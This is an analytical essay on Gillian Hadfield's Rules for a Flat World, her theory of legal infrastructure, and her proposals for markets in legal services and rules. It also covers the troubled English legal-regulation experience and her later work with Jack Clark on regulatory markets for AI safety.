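# Gillian Hadfield's "Rules for a Flat World" and her proposals for governing AI

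## The book's diagnosis of why law has fallen behind

Gillian K. Hadfield, the author of *Rules for a Flat World*, is a lawyer and economist who now teaches at Johns Hopkins University. According to LawNext's *Gillian Hadfield on Redesigning Our Legal Systems* (2019), her thesis is that a global, digital economy has pushed law to its limits, and that law is now too expensive, too hard to follow and too far removed from the people who rely on it. She proposes competition among those who sell legal help and among those who write rules. The "flat world" comes from the journalist Thomas Friedman's 2005 bestseller *The World Is Flat*, which described how technology and trade were breaking down borders and hierarchies.

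Oxford University Press released Hadfield's *Rules for a Flat World* in hardback in November 2016, though its official publication year is 2017. A 2020 paperback added a prologue on AI. When the hardback came out, Hadfield was a professor of law and of economics at the University of Southern California. She told Jao (2017), in *Remaking Our Legal System for a Better Tomorrow*, that two experiences had led her to the subject. As a young professor she went through a difficult custody case, and felt like a doctor who falls ill and learns how poorly medicine works for patients. Later she interviewed the general counsel (chief in-house lawyers) of companies such as Google, Apple and Cisco, who repeatedly told her that the legal system no longer did what they needed.

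*Rules for a Flat World* (2017) has thirteen chapters. The first five explain what law is, how people invented it and how its modern institutions developed. Chapters 6 and 7 describe the flat world and the point at which law becomes too complex and costly for it. Chapters 8 to 10 argue for markets, first in lawyers and then in rules. The last three cover the "bottom of the pyramid" (BoP), the billions of people in poor countries whom formal law barely reaches.

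### Law as a platform

Hadfield's central term is "legal infrastructure". *Legal Infrastructure and the New Economy*, her 2012 article and a forerunner of the book, defines it most fully, as "the legal resources available to individuals, organizations, and regulators to help govern relationships". These include statutes and court rulings, but also the contract templates in a law firm's files, the habits of judges, the going price of legal advice and lawyers' beliefs about which risks are worth worrying about. For example, German lawyers tend to write shorter contracts than American lawyers for similar deals, and that difference is part of the infrastructure even if the statutes are alike.

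Hadfield compares legal infrastructure to roads and power lines fairly literally. She uses "infrastructure" in an economic sense, to mean capital that many people can use for less than it would cost them to build it. For example, a clause that one lawyer drafts for one client ends up in a database, and strangers reuse it for years. Most legal infrastructure accumulates this way, as a by-product of other work, and nobody plans the whole. People tend not to notice it until it breaks.

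Legal infrastructure supports cooperation. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's interview *Rules for a Flat World* (2020), Hadfield points out that people remember Hammurabi's code, one of the earliest written bodies of law, for "an eye for an eye", but most of it concerns everyday matters such as what a man owes his neighbour after flooding his field. She calls law a shared platform for getting things done.

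The metaphor rests on a formal theory that Hadfield developed with the political scientist Barry Weingast. They first set out the model in *What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast 2012), then placed it among rival accounts in a second paper. That paper, *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast 2014), argues that most social scientists either equate law with a government strong enough to punish people or assume that people simply like obeying rules. Neither assumption explains ancient Athens, medieval Iceland or gold rush California, which all had a good deal of legal order but no central force to impose it.

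Their model has two buyers who deal repeatedly with one seller. In each period the seller can profit by harming a buyer, and a buyer can respond only by refusing to deal next time. One buyer's refusal for one period won't deter the seller, but a refusal by both will, so each buyer has to be willing to punish wrongs done to the other. But the buyers have private, differing views of what counts as a wrong, and they have no way to confer. A buyer who boycotts alone loses the benefit of trading without deterring the seller.

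Hadfield and Weingast's solution to this is a public source of verdicts, which they call a "classification institution". They borrow the term from machine learning, where a spam filter is a classifier. The institution may be a court or a single respected person, and it needs no police. It only has to label conduct as wrongful or not, and make sure everyone knows that everyone else uses the same labels. The seller then refrains from wrongful acts because he expects a double boycott if he commits one.

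Each buyer must still find it worthwhile to take part, because boycotts are a burden and some will punish acts that a particular buyer does not mind. If the common labels stray too far from one buyer's views, that buyer stops taking part, and order collapses because the boycott needs both buyers. Hadfield and Weingast derive from this several features that philosophers usually defend on moral grounds: the labels must be public, clear, stable and general, and must come from neutral reasoning in an open process. The labels must also serve everyone whose help in enforcement is essential, but this condition does not cover people whose help is not needed.

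*More Markets, More Justice* (Hadfield, 2019) describes six simple rules that gold rush miners at Jackass Gulch agreed on in 1852 for claiming a patch of ground and keeping it. Anyone who had come to look for gold could follow them, and disputes ended quickly. In Hear This Idea's interview *Gillian Hadfield on Regulatory Markets, Silly Rules, and why Humans Invented Law*, she stresses that the Athenians built curved spaces where citizens could see one another's faces as a court reached its decision, so each of them knew that all the others knew the verdict.

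If, as the theory holds, law works by giving a community one shared view of what is allowed, then rules that most people cannot follow no longer work as law, however sensible their content.

### How the system outgrew its users

Hadfield describes gains as well as losses in the history of law. In medieval Europe, lords and abbots competed to attract merchants to their fairs by offering good protection for property and contracts, and cities such as Venice sent consuls abroad to settle their traders' disputes. The law a man followed depended on his faith, his city and the whims of the local baron. From the late seventeenth century on, the nation-state replaced most of this patchwork. According to *Law in Flatland* (2016), a Theopolis Institute review that quotes the book at length, Hadfield considers this a great gain because uniform rules and professional courts gave mass manufacturing a stable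 base. But rule-making also became a near-monopoly of officials, judges and lawyers.

That arrangement suited large firms that made standard goods mainly for a home market. Hadfield argued in 2012 that the newer economy has different legal needs, because business relationships now cross the borders of firms and countries far more often. Contracts go out of date sooner, and fewer of them resemble earlier ones. A company therefore needs legal work at more points but can pay less for each. When Google bought YouTube, it had to comply with the privacy, defamation and copyright laws of over a hundred countries, and its lawyers found no outside adviser who had done this before.

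Meanwhile, the legal process itself makes law more complex. Litigants press whatever reading of the words favours them, judges try to fit general language to varied facts, and rules from different sources pile up until someone has to reconcile them. Hadfield notes that the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, the first major federal regulation in the United States, had 5,800 words, the Social Security Act of 1935 had around 15,000, and the health care bill first proposed in the Senate in 2009 had 107,000. The average Supreme Court opinion roughly doubled in length between 1951 and the time of her article. Length is a crude measure of complexity, since a long statute can be clearer than a short one. But she adds that legal language is often deliberately vague, so even a patient reader cannot be sure what it will mean in a dispute.

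Complexity costs money because every added step takes time and creates another chance for a mistake or dispute. Beyond some point people need a specialist, and those who cannot pay for one lose access to the rules altogether. This creates a new inequality between the organisations that write the terms and the people who click "agree".

In most industries, customers would reject products that are too hard to use. Hadfield observes that phone makers have added ever more functions while keeping their devices usable, because buyers abandon a phone they cannot work. Lawyers and judges face hardly any such pressure. They have similar schooling, take the same examinations and work mostly among other lawyers, who are also the only people to test what they produce. Users may complain, but they have no alternative. No one outside the profession corrects its work either. Lippe's *Will Trump make legal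 infrastructure 'great again'?* quotes a passage in which Hadfield writes that there is effectively no research money for inventing new kinds of legal systems.

### The evidence

The 2019 essay relies largely on two figures to argue that ordinary people cannot follow the rules they live under. One is that reading every privacy policy a person meets online, which hardly anyone does, would take about 250 hours a year. This figure comes from *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), by McDonald and Cranor of Carnegie Mellon University. The paper took the policies of the 75 most popular websites and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute, which gave ten minutes per policy. The ABA Journal's *Want to Actually Read Online Privacy Policies?* gives the estimated number of websites a person visits each year as 1,462, which brings the total to 244 hours, or 40 minutes a day.

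The other figure concerns arbitration clauses, by which customers give up the right to take a company to court. In *"Whimsy Little Contracts" with Unexpected Consequences* (2015), Sovern, Greenberg and colleagues showed 668 American consumers a typical credit card contract containing such a clause. Of these, 43 per cent noticed the clause, but most of them still believed they could sue over a large sum. Fewer than 9 per cent knew both that the clause existed and that it kept them out of court. When asked about their own contracts, 303 respondents said they had never accepted an arbitration clause, but 264 of them had. Public Citizen's *Important Roseanna Sommers study finds consumers don’t understand arbitration clauses* reports that in a later study by Sommers, under 1 per cent of respondents understood the clause's full significance, including the loss of a jury and of the right to appeal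 a legal error.

These studies give good evidence that people don't understand the documents, but much less evidence about why. Companies wrote the documents, not legislatures, and the American regulator had deliberately held back from privacy legislation in the hope that firms would compete for customers by offering better terms. McDonald and Cranor conclude that this hope failed, which is awkward for Hadfield, whose remedy is more competition. She concedes part of this. She accepts that a business chooses the law when it deals with a consumer, and she wants public rules to protect people who cannot choose well for themselves.

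Hadfield's evidence from large companies comes from interviews and surveys. Kent Walker of Google told her that in ten years no dispute had depended on the exact wording of a non-disclosure agreement, yet his staff still spent a lot of time haggling over them. Harvey Anderson of Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, said that his outside lawyers did not know how a business like his worked. In a 2006 survey of 250 corporate counsel, 68 per cent would not recommend their main law firm, while only 2 per cent named lower rates as the way to win their business. Companies, then, mostly complain about getting the wrong help. Hadfield traces this to the same closed profession that leaves consumers with no help, though a cure for one problem might do little for the other.

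Hadfield acknowledges that her evidence is "largely anecdotal" and does not prove her case. Her argument ultimately rests on theory, because nobody can measure the absence of something not yet invented. Before the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, for example, no one could have shown that the country lacked a hub-and-spoke network.

Practising lawyers were unpersuaded. Peter Kalis and Oliver Goodenough both answered that the legal market was already competitive, so clients who wanted something different could buy it. Hadfield replied in *Response to Comments* that suppliers in a protected market may compete fiercely, but that whether a market is competitive in the economist's sense depends on who may enter it, in what form and with whose money. In *The Hadfield Tunnel*, Kalis also charged that she would let dominant Silicon Valley companies live under whatever rules they chose,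 which he found hard to reconcile with democracy. She protested that he had mistaken complaints about burdensome rules for a wish to have none. Her original article had also left the "political elements" of law, such as citizens' rights, to legislatures and proposed markets only for the economic part. Much then depends on where the line between the two falls, and it is hard to see one in areas like privacy or employment.

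### Neither less law nor simpler law

The publisher's description of Hadfield's *Rules for a flat world* explicitly rejects having less law. The theory's reason is that people cannot coordinate without a common source of verdicts, and they have more to coordinate about in a complicated economy.

Hadfield thinks campaigns for simpler rules, such as those for plain language or a shorter tax code, usually fail because they remove some existing complexity but leave in place the pressures that produced it. Completely simple rules would also be bad. Under such a rule, a landlord could either always evict a tenant or never do so. Mining law now fills volumes partly because it covers safety, the environment and the interests of Native Americans, as well as who gets the claim. Hadfield wants the right amount of complexity, and she believes that providers will find it only if they lose customers when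 they get it wrong.

### People whom formal law does not reach

The final chapters apply the diagnosis to poor countries. *Hadfield's Rules for a Flat World*, by Jennejohn, quotes the publisher's description, which says that four billion people there live largely outside any formal legal framework. Many have no birth certificate and cannot prove that they own their homes, so they cannot borrow against them. The usual advice is to copy the institutions of rich countries. Cambodia ended up with a civil code modelled on Japan's, property law from Australia and a commercial court system from Canada. Hadfield thinks poor countries cannot afford this approach. Simple and effective regulation is expensive to design, which helps explain why the poorest countries often have the most burdensome procedures. The Theopolis Institute review cites her figures for Haiti, where the average person earned about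 $1,750 a year and starting a business cost about $4,000.

She looks instead to rules that people can build and enforce themselves, as the Athenians did. In microfinance, small groups of borrowers meet face to face, and social pressure rather than a court makes them repay. This is similar to the two buyers' boycott. It is uncertain whether it can work beyond a village. Hadfield hopes technology could link borrowers into larger virtual networks, but she and Weingast admitted in 2014 that they did not yet know how to create legal order where none exists.

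The borrowers' groups also bear on an objection from early 2017, when legal scholars discussed the book in a symposium on the blog PrawfsBlawg. A post on another law blog, Madisonian, collected the contributions and disputed the book's premises. It argued that calling law infrastructure does not require a choice between state and market supply, because other arrangements are possible and already in use. The political economist Elinor Ostrom, whom Hadfield and Weingast discuss, had described one such arrangement, in which communities manage a shared resource under their own rules without a government to enforce them.

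The post lists no contribution by Hadfield to the symposium, so it includes no reply from her. Her own examples support much of the objection, since neither the miners of Jackass Gulch nor the borrowers bought their rules from anyone. The objection weakens her case for replacing a closed profession with markets, but not her account of that profession's failure. To make the case for markets, she would have to show that bad rules are corrected better by customers who can leave than by members of a community who can meet and change them.

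## Markets for legal services and markets for rules

Chapters 8 to 10 of *Rules for a Flat World* contain two proposals, and a reader could accept either without the other. The first would let companies not owned by lawyers sell legal help, and the second would let private bodies compete to supply the rules themselves. The 2019 essay *More Markets, More Justice* presents both more briefly.

### Why law firms are so small

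Almost everywhere in the United States, the rules of professional conduct allow only lawyers to own, manage or finance a law firm. Hadfield blames this rule for much of the price of ordinary legal help. Her main evidence is a 2017 billing study by Clio, a company that sells management software to small law firms. It covered about 40,000 of Clio's customers, most of them firms of twelve lawyers or fewer. Clients paid $260 an hour on average, but in an eight-hour day the average lawyer did 2.3 hours of billable work, sent bills for 1.9 hours and collected payment for 1.6. That comes to $416 a day, or $52 for each hour at work. If rent, staff, marketing and insurance take half of that, as some estimates suggest, the lawyer earns about $25 an hour. A lawyer who works from home, with no secretary and no malpractice insurance, might keep $30 to $40.

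Half of the unbilled time went on administration and a third on finding clients. A large company could spread these tasks over thousands of lawyers, but building such a company takes capital, and outside investors cannot legally own a share of a law firm. Hadfield estimates that about half of the roughly 300,000 American law firms in 2012 had only one lawyer, and another fifth had between two and ten.

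She would have consumer companies such as LegalZoom or Rocket Lawyer employ most of these lawyers and handle the marketing, billing and technology. She thinks such a company could charge $30 to $50 an hour while its lawyers earned what they earn now. It could also give simple jobs, such as filing the papers for an uncontested divorce, to trained non-lawyers. Hadfield discloses in an endnote that she sits on the Legal Advisory Council of LegalZoom, which would gain from the change.

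The figures are better evidence of waste than of the price Hadfield expects. A company that charges $50 and pays the lawyer $30 has $20 left for everything else, and only if the lawyer has paying work all day. If it charges $30, it has almost nothing left. The ownership rule alone cannot explain why firms are small, because it also governs corporate law firms with thousands of lawyers. The rule probably matters most in services for ordinary people, where a company has to spend heavily on a brand and software before the first client pays.

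Many lawyers fear that an employee of a profit-making company will put the company before the client. Hadfield answers that lawyers still owe their clients loyalty whoever owns the firm, and that the state can regulate legal companies as it regulates other businesses. She admits that such regulation sometimes fails, as when carmakers cheated on emissions tests and banks cheated when opening accounts. She argues that people accept this risk in medicine and banking because most customers, most of the time, get what they paid for.

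Utah and Arizona have loosened the ownership rule. In August 2020 Utah's supreme court opened a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which firms with outside owners, and some providers who are not lawyers, may sell legal services if they report data on complaints. Arizona's supreme court abolished the rule from January 2021 and now licenses "alternative business structures", legal services firms that nonlawyers may own, manage or finance. In both states investors decide which clients to pursue, and they may find eviction cases less attractive than injury claims, where a win pays for the work.

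England and Wales had opened law firms to outside owners earlier, under the Legal Services Act 2007, and people there still struggle to get legal help. In November 2026 the House of Commons justice committee concluded that the regulatory framework "does not serve access to justice well", as Rose (2026) reported in *Justice committee backs major legal regulation reform*. The committee had come to think that improving access is the government's job, and it listed public funding, legal education and the running of the courts among the main ways to do it. This suggests that ownership reform achieves less on its own than Hadfield's billing calculations imply, though it does not prove that the reform failed, because prices might have been even higher without outside owners.

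### From private contract law to superregulation

Hadfield proposed a market in rules long before the book. In the magazine Regulation (2001), she proposed privatising commercial law, but only for dealings between corporations. She argued that a state has a monopoly on force by definition but need not write every rule it enforces. Medieval merchants, for example, knew how to design good trading rules but lacked the power to enforce them over long distances, so they wrote the rules and local rulers, who had the power but not the knowledge, enforced them.

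In Hadfield's modern version, imaginary companies sell whole packages of contract law. SimpleContracts Inc. accepts only contracts in plain language, reads them strictly and decides any dispute within two weeks of a complaint. PreventiveContracting Inc. looks for early signs of trouble so that fewer deals break down. OldReliable Inc. sells the existing American commercial code, including lawyers and full-scale discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence. Two corporations choose a package when they sign their contract, and the public courts enforce the result. Unlike courts, the providers lose business if their procedures are worth less than they cost.

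Trade associations of diamond merchants and grain sellers already worked somewhat like this. When a trader exploited a loophole, the association would often apply the rule as written and let him win. Sometimes the other members then learned what he had done, and his reputation suffered. At other times the association considered whether the loophole was costly enough to be worth closing. A common-law judge would instead have added an interpretation to the rule, without anyone asking whether the extra complexity was worth it.

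In the Regulation article, Hadfield left the political or "justice" functions of law to the state, as she would again in 2012, and justified private law only where efficiency is the sole value at stake. She also expected the market to be hard to start, because no newcomer could match public law's vast stock of precedents. The state might have to withdraw from some fields to make room for private providers, and step in again later if one came to dominate.

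By 2019 Hadfield had extended the market for rules beyond dealings between corporations to pollution, rented housing and perhaps divorce. A contract between two companies mostly affects those companies, but a factory's smoke also affects its neighbours, and a market in which the factory picks the rules it prefers would ignore them. Her solution was superregulation, in which the government licenses and audits competing private regulators instead of regulating businesses directly.

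Her main example is a limit on pollution. Many governments already set a limit and let each factory decide how to meet it. Under superregulation, the government sets the limit and licenses several private companies to work out methods of meeting it. Every factory must sign up with one of these private regulators, pay its fees and follow its methods. One regulator might require particular equipment while another prescribes how the factory runs its processes, and their prices may differ. Each must show the government that pollution across all the factories it regulates stays within the limit. A regulator that cannot show this loses its licence, and its factories must find another regulator.

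The phrase "across all" matters because a government that looks only at the average could let one factory poison its neighbourhood while cleaner ones elsewhere keep the average down. That might be acceptable for a gas that mixes in the atmosphere, but not for a chemical in a river. The government would have to choose its measure carefully, which is some of the technical work that superregulation is supposed to spare it.

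Hadfield defends the extra layer, which looks like more bureaucracy, by analogy with the car industry. Carmakers buy brakes from specialists, who make them better and more cheaply because they sell to many manufacturers. A specialist regulator could likewise spread the cost of a good monitoring system across many businesses. The government would also have less to oversee, because a city would watch perhaps five or ten housing regulators instead of thousands of landlords. Private rule-makers are already common, but Hadfield finds that they usually either hold a monopoly, like the American securities regulator FINRA, or offer standards that businesses may ignore, like those for well-managed forests. Her scheme would require businesses to be regulated but let them choose their regulator.

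Hadfield attaches conditions to a market for rules. People differ in how well they can judge a supplier of rules, so consumers and employees still need public law to keep others from exploiting them. The suppliers must really compete, and she worries that platforms such as Google and Facebook already set rules online without enough rivals. Everyone with a stake must also have some say in choosing who provides the law, which is hardest to arrange for outsiders, for instance on workplace safety or data security. None of this works unless the government can find out when a private regulator falls short.

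### Justice, and the cost of variety

Palma Joy Strand of Creighton University, who reviewed the book for *Design Issues* in April 2020, agreed that law is failing today's world but was less sure that markets are the solution. She argued that justice and equity are goals of law but not market values. She also pointed out that people already do much of the work of governing outside government, in networks where they deliberate, make policy and settle conflicts, and she wanted reform to build on those networks. Her first point is harder for Hadfield to answer, because markets respond to people according to what they can spend, while a tenant facing eviction should get a fair hearing whether or not she has money.

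Hadfield's best answer is that she leaves questions of justice to elected governments, which set the goals, while private regulators compete only over how to reach them. She also thinks the present system does badly by Strand's own standard. In many places, according to Hadfield, more than 80 per cent of tenants in eviction cases have no lawyer, and they face confusing procedures in chaotic courtrooms. Under superregulation a city might demand safe housing, timely rent and a quick, fair hearing for both sides. One private regulator could monitor buildings and tenants' finances for early signs of trouble. Another could run an online system for complaints and simple disputes. The city would then check whether tenants as well as landlords were satisfied and understood their rights.

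But businesses choose their own regulators, so in housing the landlord would choose. Hadfield expects tenants' organisations to publicise bad regulators. She also expects those regulators to face pressure from tenants who can afford to move, which would help tenants who cannot. That pressure would be weak in a city with few empty flats, and tenants would then depend on how well the city measured fairness, which is much harder to quantify than pollution.

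The legal scholar Robert Bone questioned whether anyone can separate efficiency from justice so neatly in *Decentralizing the Lawmaking Function* (2012), written before Hadfield's book came out. He was criticizing earlier papers by Hadfield and by the law professors Larry Ribstein and Bruce Kobayashi. In a footnote, he says that Hadfield's division between law's economic and democratic functions does not persuade him, because most laws serve several purposes at once. People disagree about which purposes a law should serve, and democracies usually settle such disagreements by voting. Superregulation meets part of this objection because the government sets goals for both economic and social matters, so the division is no longer needed. But goals are never complete. A private housing regulator that decides how much evidence a tenant may present is also deciding how much accuracy is worth paying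 for, which is partly a question of justice.

Bone's main concern was cost. Public law is fairly uniform, so lawyers know what its standard phrases mean, and judges can rely on earlier cases. An active market would produce many novel contracts, company charters and procedures without such a history. Disputes would be more common and harder to settle, and some would end up in public courts at the taxpayer's expense. If a statute allowed private law only under certain conditions, the parties could also dispute whether those conditions were met.

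Kobayashi and Ribstein had built a model in which a company chooses between a public statute that fits it badly and a private form that fits it well. The company is worse off if its form fits badly, or if it has to reorganise because a court refuses to enforce the private form. When courts are equally likely to enforce both, the company benefits from having the choice, because it gets a better fit at no extra risk. Bone replied that courts will probably enforce familiar public law more often, even if the private form has the same official status, and that lawsuits over unfamiliar rules will cost more. The better fit may then not be worth the added risk and legal bills.

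He acknowledged that this was plausible speculation and reported evidence against it. In 2001 Kobayashi and Ribstein had compared two forms of American business organisation, one of which could draw on existing partnership law. Most firms chose the other, so a stock of precedent may be worth less than lawyers suppose. Hadfield could add that her private providers would settle most disputes themselves, and that a company like SimpleContracts would attract customers by keeping disputes short. Under superregulation the government checks overall results, so judges would not need to interpret every private rule.

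Hadfield's answer works best for two corporations that have chosen the same provider. It is less convincing when a dispute involves outsiders, or businesses under different regulators, because someone then has to decide whose rules apply. Hadfield accepted in her 2001 Regulation article that uniform law may sometimes be worth more than all the benefits of competition. Superregulation also goes well beyond what Bone wanted, which was to confine private lawmaking to customised contracts, company charters and narrow rules, preferably where everyone affected consents.

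### England and Wales as a test

Hadfield called the regulation of legal services in the United Kingdom the clearest example of her model. The 2007 Act, which covers England and Wales, created the Legal Services Board, a public body that oversees the legal professions' regulators rather than regulating lawyers itself. She admitted that these regulators hardly competed, because they had grown out of the professions' own associations and their different educational requirements made it hard to switch between them. She hoped for more competition from alternative business structures, which by her account had been able to choose between the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) and the Bar Standards Board, the regulator of barristers, since 2015.

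The eight regulators now under the Board differ too much in size to be equal rivals. The Legal Futures opinion piece *The case for a single legal services regulator* reports that the SRA regulates just under 165,000 lawyers, the Bar Standards Board just under 17,500 and the Costs Lawyer Standards Board 710.

One professional body did try to change its regulator. CILEX, which represents legal executives, wanted to move its members from CILEx Regulation to the SRA. The plan became public in July 2022, and CILEx Regulation and the Law Society, the solicitors' professional body, opposed it. The Legal Services Board eventually decided that CILEX had the power in principle to switch, according to Legal Futures' *CILEX can press ahead with talking to SRA about switching regulator*. The SRA agreed to take on the legal executives because most people found the existing landscape "bamboozling", but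 it dropped the plan in 2026, according to Legal Futures' *SRA and CILEX end talks on transferring regulation of legal executives*. CILEx Regulation still maintains that the move would have been unlawful. Those who favoured the switch wanted a simpler system rather than more competition.

The SRA said it dropped the plan because it had to "prioritise work to safeguard client money", according to its draft business plan, quoted in Today's Conveyancer's *SRA shelves CILEX transfer four year delay*. By then the Legal Services Board had commissioned two independent reviews of how the SRA had handled failing law firms. The first, published in October 2024, concerned Axiom Ince, where clients' money had disappeared. The second, a year later, concerned SSB Group. Both found that the SRA had not acted adequately, according to the Law Society's *SSB collapse*. The SRA somewhat resisted the first review's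 criticisms, as Taylor (2025) observed in *Legal Services Board report into the regulation of SSB Group Limited*, but it accepted the second's in full.

SSB ran "no win, no fee" claims over badly installed cavity wall insulation. It handled them poorly, and many clients unexpectedly faced claims for the other side's legal costs, as the SRA acknowledged in its apology. Although the SRA had received more than 100 reports about the firm, its investigators concluded in April 2023 that SSB was financially stable. The firm then owed £128 million to litigation funders, who lend money to pay for lawsuits. The debt had passed £200 million by the time SSB collapsed in January 2024, according to Legal Futures' *We messed up*. Because the money was debt, the case is only indirect evidence about outside ownership, but it shows how badly a regulator can misjudge a firm that serves ordinary people on a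 large scale with other people's money.

In its *Statement of Censure* (2026), issued in March, the Legal Services Board found that the SRA's teams did not share information, so nobody saw the pattern in the complaints. It also found that staff relied too much on SSB's assurances and made too little use of their legal powers to investigate. The Board ordered the SRA to publish performance targets. Then a third firm, PM Law, collapsed, and a review found that the SRA had again missed chances to act. Rose (2026), in *Oversight regulator steps up pressure on SRA in wake of PM Law*, reported that clients of Axiom Ince and PM Law together lost around £100 million. By September 2026 the SRA had completed 48 of the 60 steps in its post-Axiom Ince action plan, but the consultants who checked them could not yet tell how well the changes worked in practice.

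Hadfield's model relies on the threat that a failing regulator will lose its licence. That threat is barely credible for the Solicitors Regulation Authority, because no other body could take on the regulation of its 165,000 lawyers. The Legal Services Board therefore used censure, directions and targets instead, after the clients had lost their money.

In July, the Ministry of Justice's *The Legal Services Board Independent Public Bodies Review* (2026), by the former consumer advocate Richard Lloyd, also criticised the overseer, finding that the Board "has lost its way" and that its oversight had fallen short of what Parliament could expect. In a statement by the Legal Services Board (2026), its chair accepted a share of responsibility for the failure to protect consumers. Lloyd described the system as something of a "regulatory maze" and recommended a new framework by 2029. According to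 Rose's *Mixed response to government review of legal services regulation* (2026), the government has agreed to a comprehensive review but not to that date.

Reformers there now mostly want fewer regulators. The justice committee suggested that a single regulator would simplify the system, and the Legal Services Consumer Panel, which represents users of legal services, called the present arrangement "broken by design", the Law Gazette reported. The Bar Council, which represents barristers, opposes merging the specialist regulators, but it does not argue for competition between them either.

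Hadfield could fairly reply that England and Wales never had the market she described. Each regulator mostly oversees one profession, and few lawyers can switch to another regulator, so the SRA's failures are those of a near-monopoly. But her scheme also depends on a public body noticing when a private regulator falls short, and on this point the English evidence counts against her. Competition might even have made the Board's job harder, because a firm in SSB's position would have had good reason to choose the regulator that would scrutinise it least.

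## Regulatory markets for AI

Hadfield first applied superregulation to AI in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020), a paper she drafted in 2019 with Jack Clark, who was then at the AI company OpenAI. The paper renamed the idea the "regulatory market". They rewrote it in 2023 as *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023), which traces the proposal to chapter 10 of *Rules for a Flat World*. The law journal *Jurimetrics* published an expanded version in 2026. By 2023, Clark worked at Anthropic, another AI developer, and Hadfield listed OpenAI among her affiliations, so both had ties to companies that the scheme would regulate.

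### Two deficits

Hadfield argued in the book that law had become too slow and costly for its users. The AI papers add another problem, a "technical deficit", which is the inability of governments to turn public goals into workable technical requirements. Engineers can predict how a car engine will behave because they designed it to work in a particular way, but an AI model's behaviour results from training on data, and customers then use the model for purposes its developers never tested. Officials can't just write down what a safe model must do, because the methods for checking it mostly do not exist yet. Governments are also badly placed to pay for developing those methods. In 2017 Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $16.5 billion on research and development, while the US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion in total.

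Many governments leave the details to standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, a company that follows the official European standards is presumed to comply with the law. Hadfield and Clark think such bodies did well with screw threads, steel rails and steam boilers because everyone agreed on the aims, such as preventing boiler explosions. There is no such agreement about AI. In 2021 ISO published a technical report on bias in AI systems that sets out statistical measures of it. But regulators, judges and juries, who are ultimately accountable to the public, normally decide whether an employer's software discriminates unlawfully. Engineers on a standards committee lack that accountability, a problem known as the "democratic deficit". Competition among standards bodies would not fix this, since it could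 only make their guidance more detailed. Safety testing inside AI companies has the same defect, however good the engineers are.

China complicates the technical half of this argument. Its standards administration quickly turned a 2023 regulation on generative AI into numerical tests, which require a model to refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a set of permitted ones. Hadfield and Clark point out that the Communist Party has a presence inside Chinese companies, which gives the state insight into the technology that Western governments lack. Counting refusals is also much easier than finding out whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

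### How the market would work

A regulatory market works like superregulation. Companies must hire one of several private regulators, which keep their licences only if their customers meet the outcome the government sets. For self-driving cars, the outcome could be a metric, such as a maximum accident rate, or a principle, such as public confidence in road safety. Its contract with a company, together with the government's authorisation, would let a private regulator impose requirements and collect fines. One regulator might analyse data from the cars to spot risky driving, and might even be able to change their software. The government would track accidents among each regulator's customers, and could suspend, restrict or revoke its licence.

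Private regulators are meant to compete on cost and method, not on how fully their customers achieve the required outcome, because the licence already requires that outcome. Clark and Hadfield give the example of commercial drones. An attacker can fool a drone's image-recognition software by slightly altering what the drone sees. A regulator could win customers with a cheaper way of training the software to resist such attacks, but not by tolerating more of them. Clark and Hadfield leave some room for competition on safety. A regulator with a better safety record might attract customers through good publicity, or the government might reward it with a temporary exclusive right to part of the market.

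The American securities regulator FINRA already has several of these features. It is a private body that oversees stockbrokers on the government's behalf, and brokers who deal with the public have to submit to it. But they cannot switch to a rival, so FINRA has little commercial reason to look for better methods. To keep a regulatory market competitive, the government might cap each regulator's market share and make regulators hand over a customer's test results when that customer switches to another.

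The Jurimetrics version also applies regulatory markets to biological weapons. Developers of the most advanced AI models would have to hire a licensed company for "red-teaming", or trying to make a model do harm. To get a licence, a testing company would have to show that its work justifies high confidence that a model does not help terrorists make dangerous toxins. An expert group in government would decide what counts as high confidence and revise its view as it learned more. The group could not compare rates of biological attacks as it could compare rates of car accidents, because it could not wait for a series of attacks to happen. It would have to judge the testers' methods instead, which requires much of the technical knowledge that governments are supposed to lack. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets reduce the need for experts in government but do not remove it.

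### Seven regulators and three countries

Hadfield and Clark also want to spare companies from meeting a different set of rules in every country. They imagine seven private regulators that check whether facial recognition works equally well for different demographic groups. Regulators 1 to 3 audit the system's training data, Regulators 4 to 6 run statistical tests on its results, and Regulator 7 puts test cases before a panel of people, rather like a jury. Canada licenses all seven. Japan does not trust the panels and licenses only 1 to 6. The United Arab Emirates considers checks on training data insufficient and licenses only 4 to 7. A company that chooses Regulator 4, 5 or 6 can therefore use the same regulator in all three countries.

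| Company | Regulator hired | What the regulator examines | Markets opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | Training data | Canada, Japan |
| Y | 4 | Statistics on results | Canada, Japan, UAE |
| Z | 7 | Test cases, before a panel | Canada, UAE |

Each country keeps its own demographic targets, so the three governments don't have to agree on a common rule. Company X may have to give different guarantees in Canada and Japan, but it deals with only one regulator and one method. If Company Z wants to enter Japan, it can hire Regulator 6 as well.

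The example also suggests the variety might not last. Regulators 4, 5 and 6 have licences everywhere, so a company that wants all three markets needs only one of them. The other four regulators must be cheaper or easier to work with to stay in business. Hadfield and Clark expect some pressure of this kind. Company Z might lobby Japan to accept Regulator 7, and a poorer country might rely on the checks of richer ones. They consider this acceptable because each country keeps the legal right to change its mind.

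A similar system exists for medical devices. Regulators from several rich countries spent about two decades trying to agree on uniform rules, and gave up in 2011. Their successors set up a programme in which a manufacturer pays one approved private auditor, and Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States all accept the report. According to Clark and Hadfield, the number of participating manufacturers rose from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018. This is good evidence that countries can share auditors without sharing all their rules. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the model, because governments still write the standards, often in detail, and the auditors only check that manufacturers meet them.

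### The customer is the regulated company

*Rules for a Flat World* argues that law goes wrong because the people who use it cannot take their business elsewhere. In a regulatory market, AI companies can switch regulators, so a private regulator has reason to listen to their complaints about cost and delay, which are useful. But someone whom a facial recognition system wrongly identifies buys nothing from the regulator and cannot switch to another. Like the factory's neighbours under superregulation, that person depends on the outcomes the government sets and on how well it checks that they are met.

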